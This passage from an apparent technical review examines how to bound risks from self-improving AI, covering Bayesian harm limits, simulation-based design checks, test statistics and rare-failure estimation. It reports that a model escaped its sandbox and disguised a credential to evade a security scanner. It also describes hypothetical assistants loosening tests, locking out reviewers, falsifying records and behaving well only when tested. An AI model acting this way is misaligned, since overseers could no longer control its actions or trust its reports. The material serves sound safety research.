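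ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of applied projects and turned to cyber-security. By late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed eight cyber-security projects worth £22 million, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to the same source, ARIA is also inviting new teams to build verified software in eight-week cycles, with a separate partner attacking each system. The programme is due to end in 2027.

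ARIA cancelled the part that was supposed to develop the general-purpose method, so the new projects will mainly provide evidence about software and hardware with well-defined jobs. ARIA's reasons for these changes do not include a finding that world models do not work.

### The most pessimistic plausible theory

The cooling controller's verifier had only one world model. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a verifier with many world models and uncertainty about which is right. They call each model a theory. A theory gives probabilities for what the system will observe and for the harm that a proposed action will cause. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, theories that predicted them well gain probability and the others lose it. The updated probability is called the posterior.

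Suppose the assistant asks to restart one of the company's servers, and three theories remain. Under theory A the restart is routine, under B a small fault is possible, and under C the server runs the reviewers' controls.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Running total of posteriors | Plausible if α is at most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.70 | 1 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.263 |
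| C | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.4 ≈ 0.023.

If C is true, the real risk is 0.4, about 17 times the average. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the highest probability of harm given by any theory that is still plausible. If the true theory is among these, the highest estimate cannot be below the real risk.

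To decide which theories are plausible, they rank them from the highest posterior to the lowest and choose a number α between 0 and 1. The nth theory is plausible if

P(n) ≥ α × [P(1) + P(2) + … + P(n)],

where P(n) is its posterior. Theory C passes only if 0.05 is at least α × 1.00. The limit on harm is therefore 0.4 if α is 0.05 or less, 0.01 if α is above 0.05 but no more than about 0.263, and 0.001 if α is higher still. The last two limits are below the average of 0.023, so the rule is only as cautious as the choice of α.

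The theorem restricts that choice. Let δ be the chance of failure that the company will accept for the guarantee. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the plausible theories,

for every action and at every time. The proof tracks 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. Because the true theory generates the data, this quantity cannot rise on average. A positive quantity like this has a chance of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. That is enough to keep it on the plausible list, because the running total in the test is never more than 1.

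If the three theories began with equal priors of 1/3, a 99% guarantee would require α below about 0.0033. Theory C would then count, so the limit on harm would be 0.4. To get a limit of 0.01 instead, the company would have to set α above 0.05 and accept a more than 15% chance that the guarantee fails.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source, which would be a poor fit for an assistant that keeps changing what it does. It uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and probability of harm, which here is C again, with a product of 0.02. The result holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much.

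The more general theorem does not need independent data, but it requires the true theory to be among the candidates, with a prior above zero. It also assumes exact posteriors, whereas Bengio and colleagues expect that neural networks would have to estimate them in practice. They leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit the estimator's mistakes.

They tested the rule in a game with ten options. A hidden list of weights, one of 1,024 possible lists, determined each option's average reward. Any reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to 0, the rule rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as the simple average. With high α, the rule usually underestimated the risk of options that had a one in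 two chance of exploding, even though it overestimated the risk of most options. A 95% guarantee with 1,024 equally likely theories would require α below about 0.00005, where the rule is very cautious.

The rule judges actions during a run, but the company can use it to calculate a limit beforehand. If it refuses every change whose estimated harm is above C and accepts at most n changes, the probability of harm over the whole run is at most

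δ + nC.

To keep this total below 1 in 1,000 over 1,000 changes, the company could set δ at 0.0005 and C at 0.0000005. It would then have to refuse any change as risky as the server restart, even if theory A were certainly true. The total also covers only harm as the company has defined it, and an unfriendly assistant could stay within the total because the rule kept blocking its plans.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

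Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as a route to AI safety, objects that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules to reason from. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have formal models and design rules for their own fields. He also argues, as Melo and colleagues do, that people can design systems to be verifiable.

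Other critics reply that knowing the laws of physics is different from having a usable model. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, and fill the gaps with measurements and wide safety margins. Someone who knew only quantum physics could not work out in practice how water freezes under pressure. A defender of Omohundro's point thinks an unlimited computer could calculate the freezing point from the known laws. Both claims may be true, but a verifier has to run on a real computer. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even perfect laws would not be enough, since whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

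They still reject the argument that the world is too complex to model. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so poor knowledge weakens the guarantee but doesn't necessarily make it false. As with any explicit risk model, the alternative is to leave the assumptions unstated. They also argue that if an AI can plan reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI only has to predict the results of the plan it chooses, while the verifier has to cover every plan it might choose. The AI's model may also be in a form that nobody can read.

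Harm may be even harder to specify than the world is to model. One critic, who supports verified software in general, gives the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to other computers. Its developers could prove that it does its own job correctly. But to prove that it will never trigger an unknown fault in somebody else's database, they would need a description of that database and of every way to damage it. The same problem arises in biology, where Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That requirement is clear if the designers can list the forbidden sequences, but proving that a newly designed sequence could not hurt anyone would take a far more complete model of the human body.

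For narrow tasks, the objections mostly concern cost and measurement. Engineers can measure how fast a server room heats up and add a margin, and few dispute what counts as too hot. Ammann points to a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, one of them a manned helicopter. Omohundro expected AI to make such proofs much cheaper, and cited forecasts that it would prove theorems as well as a human with a doctorate by 2026. In May 2026, Ammann still judged that the ability to verify software lagged behind AI agents' ability to write it.

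Making proofs easier to produce would not solve the problem of defining harm for a general self-improving system. Omohundro wants to protect computers, networks and the hardware that AI runs on, and to have trusted machines check the proofs that come with an untrusted AI's designs. He does not claim that he could prove a brain-like AI will always act safely. Critics answer that a hostile AI could build its own equipment outside the protected systems, and Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem. His long-term plan would require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the period before that infrastructure exists is the most dangerous.

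### When the system changes what the model describes

The cooling network can only turn the cooling on or off. Suppose the company instead gives control of the cooling to the assistant, which also decides what work the servers do. To finish its repairs sooner, the assistant might schedule enough work to heat the room by 5 degrees a minute instead of 2. One minute of failed cooling could then take the room from 31 degrees to 36. The assistant would have broken one of the world model's assumptions without intending any harm.

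In their example of a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using monitors to check whether the model's assumptions still hold, with a simpler backup system that takes over if they don't. In the server room, this would work if the monitor detected the extra heat in time and the assistant could not change the monitor or the backup. But a seed AI with access to the company's code might be able to change both, so the world model would have to cover the safeguards and every way the assistant could reach them.

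A fixed ε would also be hard to justify. The company might estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with what happened under earlier versions of the assistant. But a later version searches more widely for plans that score well, and the search may favour plans that score well because of mistakes in the model, just as it may favour plans that exploit gaps in a proof's definitions. The old estimate of ε would then be too low.

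The Bayesian rule allows the world to change, but one of its theories has to describe the changes correctly. In the game with ten options, the experimenters knew how the agent chose its actions and included this in each theory. A theory of the assistant would also have to cover how its successors choose actions, which the Vingean principle suggests nobody can predict in detail. The rule could still be used, because a theory needs only to give the right probabilities, but the company couldn't directly check that any theory on its list did so.

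The assistant might also interfere with the evidence. Bengio and colleagues imagine one theory that predicts when harm occurs and another that predicts when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the two. If the assistant falsifies a record, the new data fit the second theory better, and the first theory may lose much of its posterior probability even though it is true.

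Before that happens, both theories are likely to be on the plausible list if α is small enough. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the pessimistic rule will give a high estimate for any plan to falsify a record, so the company can refuse it. This protects the company against the first attempt, but if that attempt succeeds, the verifier will learn from false records from then on.

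## Simulations and tests on earlier systems

People can also use a world model to see what a design would try to do, even when the design exists only on paper. They put the design into the model, let it act there, and look for problems. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* points out that testing and formal verification apply only to particular systems that already exist. It recommends using the mathematical structure of whole classes of future agents to work out how they would behave. In 2011, for example, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed, without building any such agent, that several kinds of advanced agent would maximise their reward by taking direct control of their own inputs.

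### Running a design inside a model

*Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes a procedure for examining a single design. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, considered agents that have an explicit utility function and plan by looking ahead. A history, h, is the sequence of actions and observations so far. The agent values it as

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max v(ha),

where u(h) is the utility of the history, a is a possible next action, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later utility count for less. To find v(ha), the agent averages over the observations that its world model predicts after action a. It then takes the action with the highest value.

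The procedure has four steps.

1. A learning program studies a record of people and their surroundings and picks the model that best explains it. Each candidate model's score is the probability it gives to the record, multiplied by 4 to the power of minus its length in bits. A model that is ten bits longer therefore has to make the record about a million times more probable.
2. The designers put the proposed agent into this model, where it deals with simulated people and objects.
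3. They run the simulation to a fixed end date, and repeat it many times because chance events make each run different.
4. Only then do they look at the results. Hibbard imagined an interactive map, like the software that scientists use to explore weather forecasts, along with statistics on human health and wealth.

Suppose the company's design gives the assistant utility for every test its repairs pass. In some runs, the simulated assistant might loosen the tests and later lock out the reviewers who object. The company could see this on the map, or in a statistic such as the share of repairs that reviewers reject.

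The simulation doesn't have to forecast the real future accurately, because the agent acts on its predictions whether or not they are right. The simulation shows the designers the future that the agent expects to fulfil its motivations best. If the agent locks out the reviewers in the simulation, its design gives it a reason to try this in reality, even if the attempt would fail.

A simulation that shows no problem is much weaker evidence than one that does. The model may contain no way to reach the reviewers' controls, but a later version of the assistant, with a better model, may find one. Hibbard's argument also requires a utility function that designers can write into the simulation. A trained network has no such function, so the company would have to train the assistant first and then run it in the simulator, which is a sandbox test.

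The learning program needs data on what happens when an AI acts, but letting the AI act could be dangerous. Hibbard proposed having many safe, human-level AI agents act in its place, so the company would already need such agents. He restricted the models to programs with finite memory, which avoids the halting problem, and proved that a finite amount of computation can find the best one. He did not have a version that a real computer could run in reasonable time.

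The agent might also work out that it is in a simulation, since its model of the real world could include the fact that people use a simulator to assess designs like this one. If its utility depended on the real world, it might then behave in whatever way would manipulate the people watching. Hibbard therefore defined utility entirely within the simulated world. The agent might still try to bribe its users by promising to work for them outside the simulation if they changed it in its favour. To remove this incentive, Hibbard gave the agent no utility after the simulation's end date and told users not to look until the run was over, when the agent could no longer gain anything from the offer.

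That cutoff distorts behaviour near the end of the run, so the simulation must continue past the period of interest. If γ is 0.99, utility counts for 1% of its present value after about 460 steps, so a company interested in 1,000 steps might simulate 1,460. Hibbard did not claim to have settled all the questions about such agents. He thought the greatest risk was that users would modify the simulator to act in the real world on their behalf.

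### GOLEM

In Hibbard's method, people search the simulated futures for dangers, whereas Goertzel designed a system that would evaluate possible futures itself before adopting a successor. In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) argued informally that such a system might keep its initial goals while radically improving its intelligence. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) describes how the system would choose its next program.

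1. A Searcher looks for candidate programs.
2. A Predictor estimates how likely each candidate is to lead to each possible future.
3. A Goal Evaluator scores those futures by how well they fulfil the goal.
4. A Metaprogram installs the candidate that is most likely to achieve the goal.

A Tester grades the Predictor by checking how well it would have predicted past events. GOLEM relies on estimates, so it can accept improvements that a Gödel machine would have to ignore for lack of a proof.

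GOLEM can also accept bad candidates. Suppose the goal is working software, and software that passed its tests has nearly always worked in the past. The Predictor gives a careful candidate a 0.95 chance of producing working software. It gives a candidate that loosens the tests a 0.98 chance, because its estimate relies on the past link between passing tests and working. GOLEM installs the second candidate, although its true chance is 0.60. The Tester would not have caught the error, because the records it used contained no cases of loosened tests.

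*Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010) is an earlier sketch of a system with almost the same components. The name comes from a friend of Goertzel's, who compared the Goal Evaluator to a parent who keeps reminding a child of its goals. Goertzel conjectured that the system would preserve its basic structure if its goal included doing so, the Goal Evaluator worked correctly and nobody tampered with the hardware. He began a proof but did not finish it. He expected goal preservation to be fairly easy under these restrictions. He thought the hard part was making a Goal Evaluator that could update its goals as the world changed while keeping to their original spirit.

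In a fixed version of GOLEM, the Goal Evaluator, Tester and Metaprogram never change. Goertzel thought this version would be easier to prove safe, but saw advantages in an adaptive version that could revise everything. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), a paper on a proposed base for such a system, says that how the system's goals would evolve is not well understood. It quotes Goertzel's intuition that they would tend towards compassion, but the company cannot derive a loss rate from that intuition.

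*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes several current self-improving agents that rely on measurement instead of proof. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, modifies its own source code and selects descendants by their benchmark scores. The paper cautions that measured gains do not by themselves establish that an agent is safe, or even that it has improved outside the conditions tested.

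### What a run of clean tests can establish

Suppose the company tests an early version of the assistant n times and sees no failures. If the assistant fails each test independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 0.05, because any higher failure rate would make that result less likely.

1. Set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.
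2. Take natural logarithms of both sides: n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3.

The bound is therefore

p ≤ about 3/n.

| Failure rate to support | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

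This does not mean the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because the company would need a prior probability for each possible rate to say that. If it considered all rates equally likely before testing, the true rate would have a 95% chance of being below about 3/(n + 1), which is nearly the same bound.

The company needs a loss rate of at most one in a million per accepted change, so it must run 3 million trials without a loss. Each trial has to be a complete self-modification followed by a reliable check that the goals are intact. If a trial takes an hour, 1,000 copies of the assistant could finish in about 125 days. If every change involves training a successor for a day, they would need more than eight years.

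Many tests provide less evidence than one independent trial. If the company writes 300 variations on each of 100 scenarios, and the assistant handles every variation of a scenario in the same way, the 30,000 tests count as only 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. The checks can also miss failures, which raises the bound. If they detect only half, it doubles to 6/n, and a check of only whether the repairs work may detect almost none of the cases in which the goals have changed.

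The rule of three also applies to simulations. If 300 runs of Hibbard's simulator showed no visible danger, the company could put the chance of a visible danger in any one run at no more than about 1%, but only for this design in the simulator's model.

### Lessons from life-critical software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this arithmetic to an aviation system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for over 1.1 million years before failing, and even 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce one failure.

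Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, also examined a common shortcut. Programmers test a program and repair it each time it fails. A reliability growth model fits a curve to the improvement and extrapolates to the latest version, which then needs less testing. For one program in an experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. If that trend continued perfectly, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

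These results are less discouraging for systems that receive few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could verify the same target in 16 days if a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. The company needs only millions of trials because its 1,000 changes are few compared with the inputs to a flight computer, but it can't carry out a self-modification in a tenth of a second.

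Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, addressed the same problem. One rule from this work is that, without other information, n hours of failure-free testing give only about even odds of another n hours without failure. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, the chance of m further clean hours is roughly

n / (n + m).

The same formula works for changes. After 1,000 clean changes, the assistant would have about a 0.5 chance of making the next 1,000 cleanly. To raise that to 0.999, the company would need about a million clean changes. The 3/n rule requires 3 million because it gives a cautious bound on the loss rate, whereas the formula averages over all possible rates.

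Aircraft do meet their targets, because engineers have other information. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that thorough study of a design can justify high prior confidence that it contains no dangerous faults. If that confidence is 95%, n hours without failure make another 10n hours without failure likely. Engineers can then use each year of safe operation to support the next, larger period. Bloomfield and Rushby note that this depends on the future resembling the past.

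Prior confidence would also help the company greatly. Suppose it is 95% confident that accepted changes cannot alter the assistant's goals, and that it then tests 19,000 changes without a failure. The worst possibility left in the other 5% is a loss rate of about 1 in 19,000. At that rate, the assistant had a 0.37 chance of passing all the tests and has a 0.05 chance of losing its goals during the next 1,000 changes. The remaining risk is

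(0.05 × 0.37 × 0.05) / 0.97 ≈ 0.001.

So 19,000 clean trials could replace millions, but the 95% confidence is hard to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently understand trained networks well enough to justify it, and they recommend surrounding the networks with simpler systems that can block dangerous actions.

### When the tested system is not the one that runs

All of these calculations assume that people will use the same system they tested, but the assistant becomes a different system after its first accepted change. Tests of version 0 measure only that version's loss rate, and the company also needs the rates of the next 999 versions.

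Small increases in the rate can compound into a large risk. Suppose 3 million clean trials have correctly established a loss rate of one in a million for the first change, but each version's rate is 1% higher than the last. By the 1,000th change, the rate is about 2 in 100. The chance that the assistant loses its goals at some point is about 0.88, compared with 0.001 if the rate had stayed constant. The company would need far more tests than it originally ran to detect a 1% increase between neighbouring versions directly.

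Reliability growth models follow a sequence of versions, but they assume that each repair tends to make the program better, whereas a self-modification can make an AI more capable and less safe. A smaller or weaker version may also pass a test because it cannot do the forbidden thing, in which case the result is no evidence of how a version that can do it would behave.

In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described a model it had built that could work on a task by itself for very long periods. OpenAI gave the model a public challenge, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post the results only on Slack. The challenge's own instructions asked for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and submitted its results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up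 on the submission when they met the same barrier.

The sandbox had worked for the earlier models partly because they were not persistent. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries built on it.

### When the tests do not resemble use

The 3/n rule also requires trials that represent the conditions of use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this is hard even for a target of 1 in 1,000, because testers must draw cases at random from an accurate picture of how people will use the system. Trying the system out in various ways doesn't produce such a sample. Self-improvement makes this harder because a system's abilities affect what people ask it to do, as when the assistant moved from repairs to servers.

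Long tasks can create failures that short tests miss. In another of OpenAI's examples, the same model tried to recover private solutions that other systems had submitted. When a security scanner blocked its attempt, it disguised a credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, and OpenAI's controls had mostly judged single actions. The company paused internal access, wrote new evaluations based on the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it.

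OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention. It published no counts, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. The changes also made the earlier tests less informative, because the repaired model and its new safeguards had to be evaluated over time themselves.

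In both incidents, the model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was getting round the scanner. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell tests from real work, might instead wait until it thought nobody was testing it. Developers can measure this ability by asking a model to sort a shuffled set of records into tests and real work. They also need to compare how it behaves in the cases it takes for tests and those it takes for real work, because a model may recognise a test without behaving any differently. If the model hides its awareness, both measurements will be too low.

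Tests should not be counted if the model behaves well because it recognises them as tests. If this happens in 90% of 30,000 tests, only 3,000 are informative, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Tests that offer a chance to do serious damage may be the easiest to recognise, since a company will rarely offer such a chance in real use. If the model recognises all of those, the company has no bound on the failures it most fears, however many tests it runs. Replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did, should make tests harder to recognise, although OpenAI notes that its reconstructions were imperfect.

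### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even very realistic tests leave out the most important difference, which is whether the AI could kill everyone or resist correction if it preferred to. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online companion to their book, divides AI development into the periods before and after an AI gains this ability. People can safely run tests only in the first period, but the results have to hold in the second.

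They compare this to checking whether a colleague called Bob would make a good dictator by giving him mock powers over a town. Bob knows that the townspeople can still stop him, so his good conduct there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers could try to fool an AI into believing that it had a chance to take over, but they would be testing a system weak enough to be fooled, with fake options. Researchers could also study the AI's internal workings and predict how it would react to a real chance. That prediction would depend on a theory of how such minds work and change as they grow, and nobody could test the theory in the conditions that count.

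Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes get things right the first time without a full test, as with space probes. They attribute this to strong predictive theories, which they think AI research lacks. They don't consider a long record of success enough, because Newton's physics predicted a vast range of events very accurately but fails at speeds near that of light. The main warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

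People who favour learning from successive systems can treat each upgrade as an experiment, even if no test reproduces the final conditions. Before releasing a new version, developers use the old one to predict how the new one will behave, then give the new one limited access and check the prediction. If their predictions keep succeeding, they have evidence about how well lessons carry over from one version to the next, which Yudkowsky and Soares say is missing. Developers can also keep each upgrade small, so that the next version is never very different from the last one they checked.

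Such experience can reveal problems that theorists would have overlooked, which was Goertzel's reason in 2010 for building early systems without waiting for a theory. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and found that improving its model on tests drawn from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves the long-run safety of a fleet, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and the repairs are imperfect.

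The two sides disagree mainly about whether failures will stay visible and repairable until people have learned enough. If the ability to defeat human control arrives gradually, and systems make clumsy attempts first, developers may get many useful warnings. OpenAI's incidents are evidence that some warnings come this way. But if a system can recognise that an early attempt would fail, it has a reason to wait, and its record could stay good until its first serious attempt. Learning by repair also requires people to survive the failure. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say recovery strategies are not directly applicable where a failure would be existential or irreversible.

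Yudkowsky and Soares's argument limits what tests can establish, but does not show that failure is likely. That conclusion rests on their further claim that researchers understand these systems very poorly. Even if developers correctly predicted a system's behaviour through 20 upgrades in a row, the 95% upper bound on their chance of being wrong about the next one would be about 14%. To lower that bound to 1 in 1,000 from the record alone, they would need about 3,000 correctly predicted upgrades, and the upgrade that first made the system able to defeat its overseers would have to be no different from the rest.

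## Estimating failures too rare to observe

By the 3/n rule, the company needs 3 million tests without a failure to support a failure rate of at most one in a million, and 3 billion for one in a billion. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wants to estimate the probability that a trained network produces a catastrophic output without first finding an input that causes one.

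### ARC's problem

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) states the problem in terms of a trained network M, a probability distribution D over the inputs it might receive, and a catastrophe detector C. The detector is a program that outputs 1 if it judges one of M's outputs catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for an input x drawn from D.

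ARC uses "catastrophic" only for behaviour that must never occur. For the assistant, x could be a task, and the detector could look for commands that disable the reviewers' controls.

Developers usually reduce such failures by adversarial training. A red team looks for inputs that make the model fail, and the developers train the model until it no longer fails on them. If the red team finds nothing, the model may be safe, or the search may have been too short. ARC proposes treating the red team's procedure as the distribution D. A procedure that found nothing in a million attempts might still have a one in a billion chance of finding a failure on each attempt, and ARC wants to estimate that chance.

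Estimating the probability of rare failures could also help with evaluation awareness. Even a model that is very good at recognising tests will probably mistake one for real work occasionally. ARC argues that catastrophes require complicated, deliberate action, so a benign model would almost never cause one by accident. A deceptive model's rare mistakes would make its rate of catastrophic behaviour much higher than a benign model's, even if that rate were only one in a trillion. The estimate would then only need to be accurate enough to tell the two kinds of model apart.

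### Searching for the rare inputs

Importance sampling makes failures common in testing, then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this. Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the assistant's tasks mentions an emergency, and the assistant disables the controls in a tenth of those. Its true failure rate is then one in a million.

1. The company builds a test set in which half the tasks mention an emergency.
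2. In 1,000 tests, about 500 mention an emergency and 50 of those end in failure.
3. Emergencies are 50,000 times more common in the tests than in use, so each failure counts as only 1/50,000 of a failure.
4. The estimate is (50/50,000)/1,000, or one in a million.

If an input x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the search, a failure on x has a weight of p(x)/q(x). The estimated probability of failure in ordinary use is the average of these weights over all the tests, counting each success as 0.

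The estimate is right on average if the search can reach every input that causes a failure, but a single search can still miss a class of these inputs. If the assistant also failed on 1 in 10,000 ordinary tasks for some unrelated reason, the 500 ordinary tasks in the test set would probably include none of these failures. The company would still estimate one in a million, though the true rate would be about 100 times higher.

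Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, automated the search in two ways. One method treats each position in the input separately and tries a token (a word or piece of a word) more often if it tends to raise the model's score for the target output. The other starts from a random input and replaces one token at a time, generally moving towards inputs with a higher score. It can therefore find combinations, such as a failure that occurs only when the last two tokens match.

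### Extrapolating from ordinary inputs

Searching for an input that produces a rare output is sometimes infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is a number computed by scrambling the input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate because hashes behave like random numbers.

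Activation extrapolation is meant for such cases. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records some of the numbers inside the network (its activations) or its output scores, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the rare output. A simple version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. If the target is on average 10 points behind, with a standard deviation of 2, the gap has to shrink by five standard deviations for the target to have the highest score, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Small errors in the fit can cause large errors in this estimate. If the standard deviation is really 2.2, the probability is nearly ten times higher.

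A more elaborate version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each recorded set of activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real runs into more than four billion artificial ones. These are realistic only if the parts vary independently. Wu and Hilton choose the parts to be uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

### Which methods did better

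Wu and Hilton tested these methods on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they used the event that the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random Spanish words. For each combination of model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, and chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

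Each method then had a budget of roughly 65,536 runs. Plain sampling with that many runs would almost never produce the target token, and if the token never appeared, the result would support only an upper bound of about 1 in 22,000 on its probability. Wu and Hilton used the best single probability guess for all the tokens in a set as a stand-in for plain sampling.

They scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss,

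p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain sampling (best single guess) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
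| Importance sampling, step-by-step search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best. Both approaches beat plain sampling, though the bell curve barely did. Even the lowest average error on the four-layer model was slightly larger than the error from overestimating every token's probability tenfold. Only the step-by-step search did no worse on four layers than on one, and that result is very little evidence about models with a hundred layers.

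Wu and Hilton's scores also depend on the true probabilities, which the company would not know. Many of the raw estimates were zero, where the loss is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has these probabilities in practice. They scored the unadjusted estimates on the same three models, using a loss that stays finite at zero. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens. Recombining the parts avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for those tokens.

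Parulekar and Liu's own method works in stages. It starts with a large set of possible activations, keeps those closest to producing the target, copies and slightly changes them, and repeats. If one in ten passes each stage and six stages reach the target, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered, and the method badly underestimated the probabilities of some tokens. It did better than recombination when the loss weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, but worse when underestimates counted much more. A company that needs an upper limit might therefore prefer recombination, although its tendency to overestimate does not guarantee that the true probability is lower than the estimate. Unlike the 3/n rule, none of these methods gives a bound with a known level of confidence.

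### From a small test to large-scale use

A developer may also want to know how the risk grows when people use a model thousands of times more than its testers did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this using each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. This is more informative than recording only whether each query caused a failure, because language models choose their outputs partly at random and the same query can succeed 999 times and fail once.

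Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it approximately follows

−log Q(n) = A·n^(−s),

where A and s are constants that they estimate from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. They justify the formula by extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of the assistant's tasks has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of making it disable the controls, and that 1 in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance. Then −log₁₀ Q falls from 4 to 3 as n rises from 100 to 1,000. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase in n multiplies −log₁₀ Q by three quarters.

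| Number of tasks, n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Chance of failure on the riskiest task |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 1 in 18 |

The first two rows come from tests and the rest are forecasts. The total risk can be high even if no single task is very risky, just as a small loss rate adds up over many changes.

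In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues measured how likely Claude models from 2024 were to give specific dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the test sizes, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

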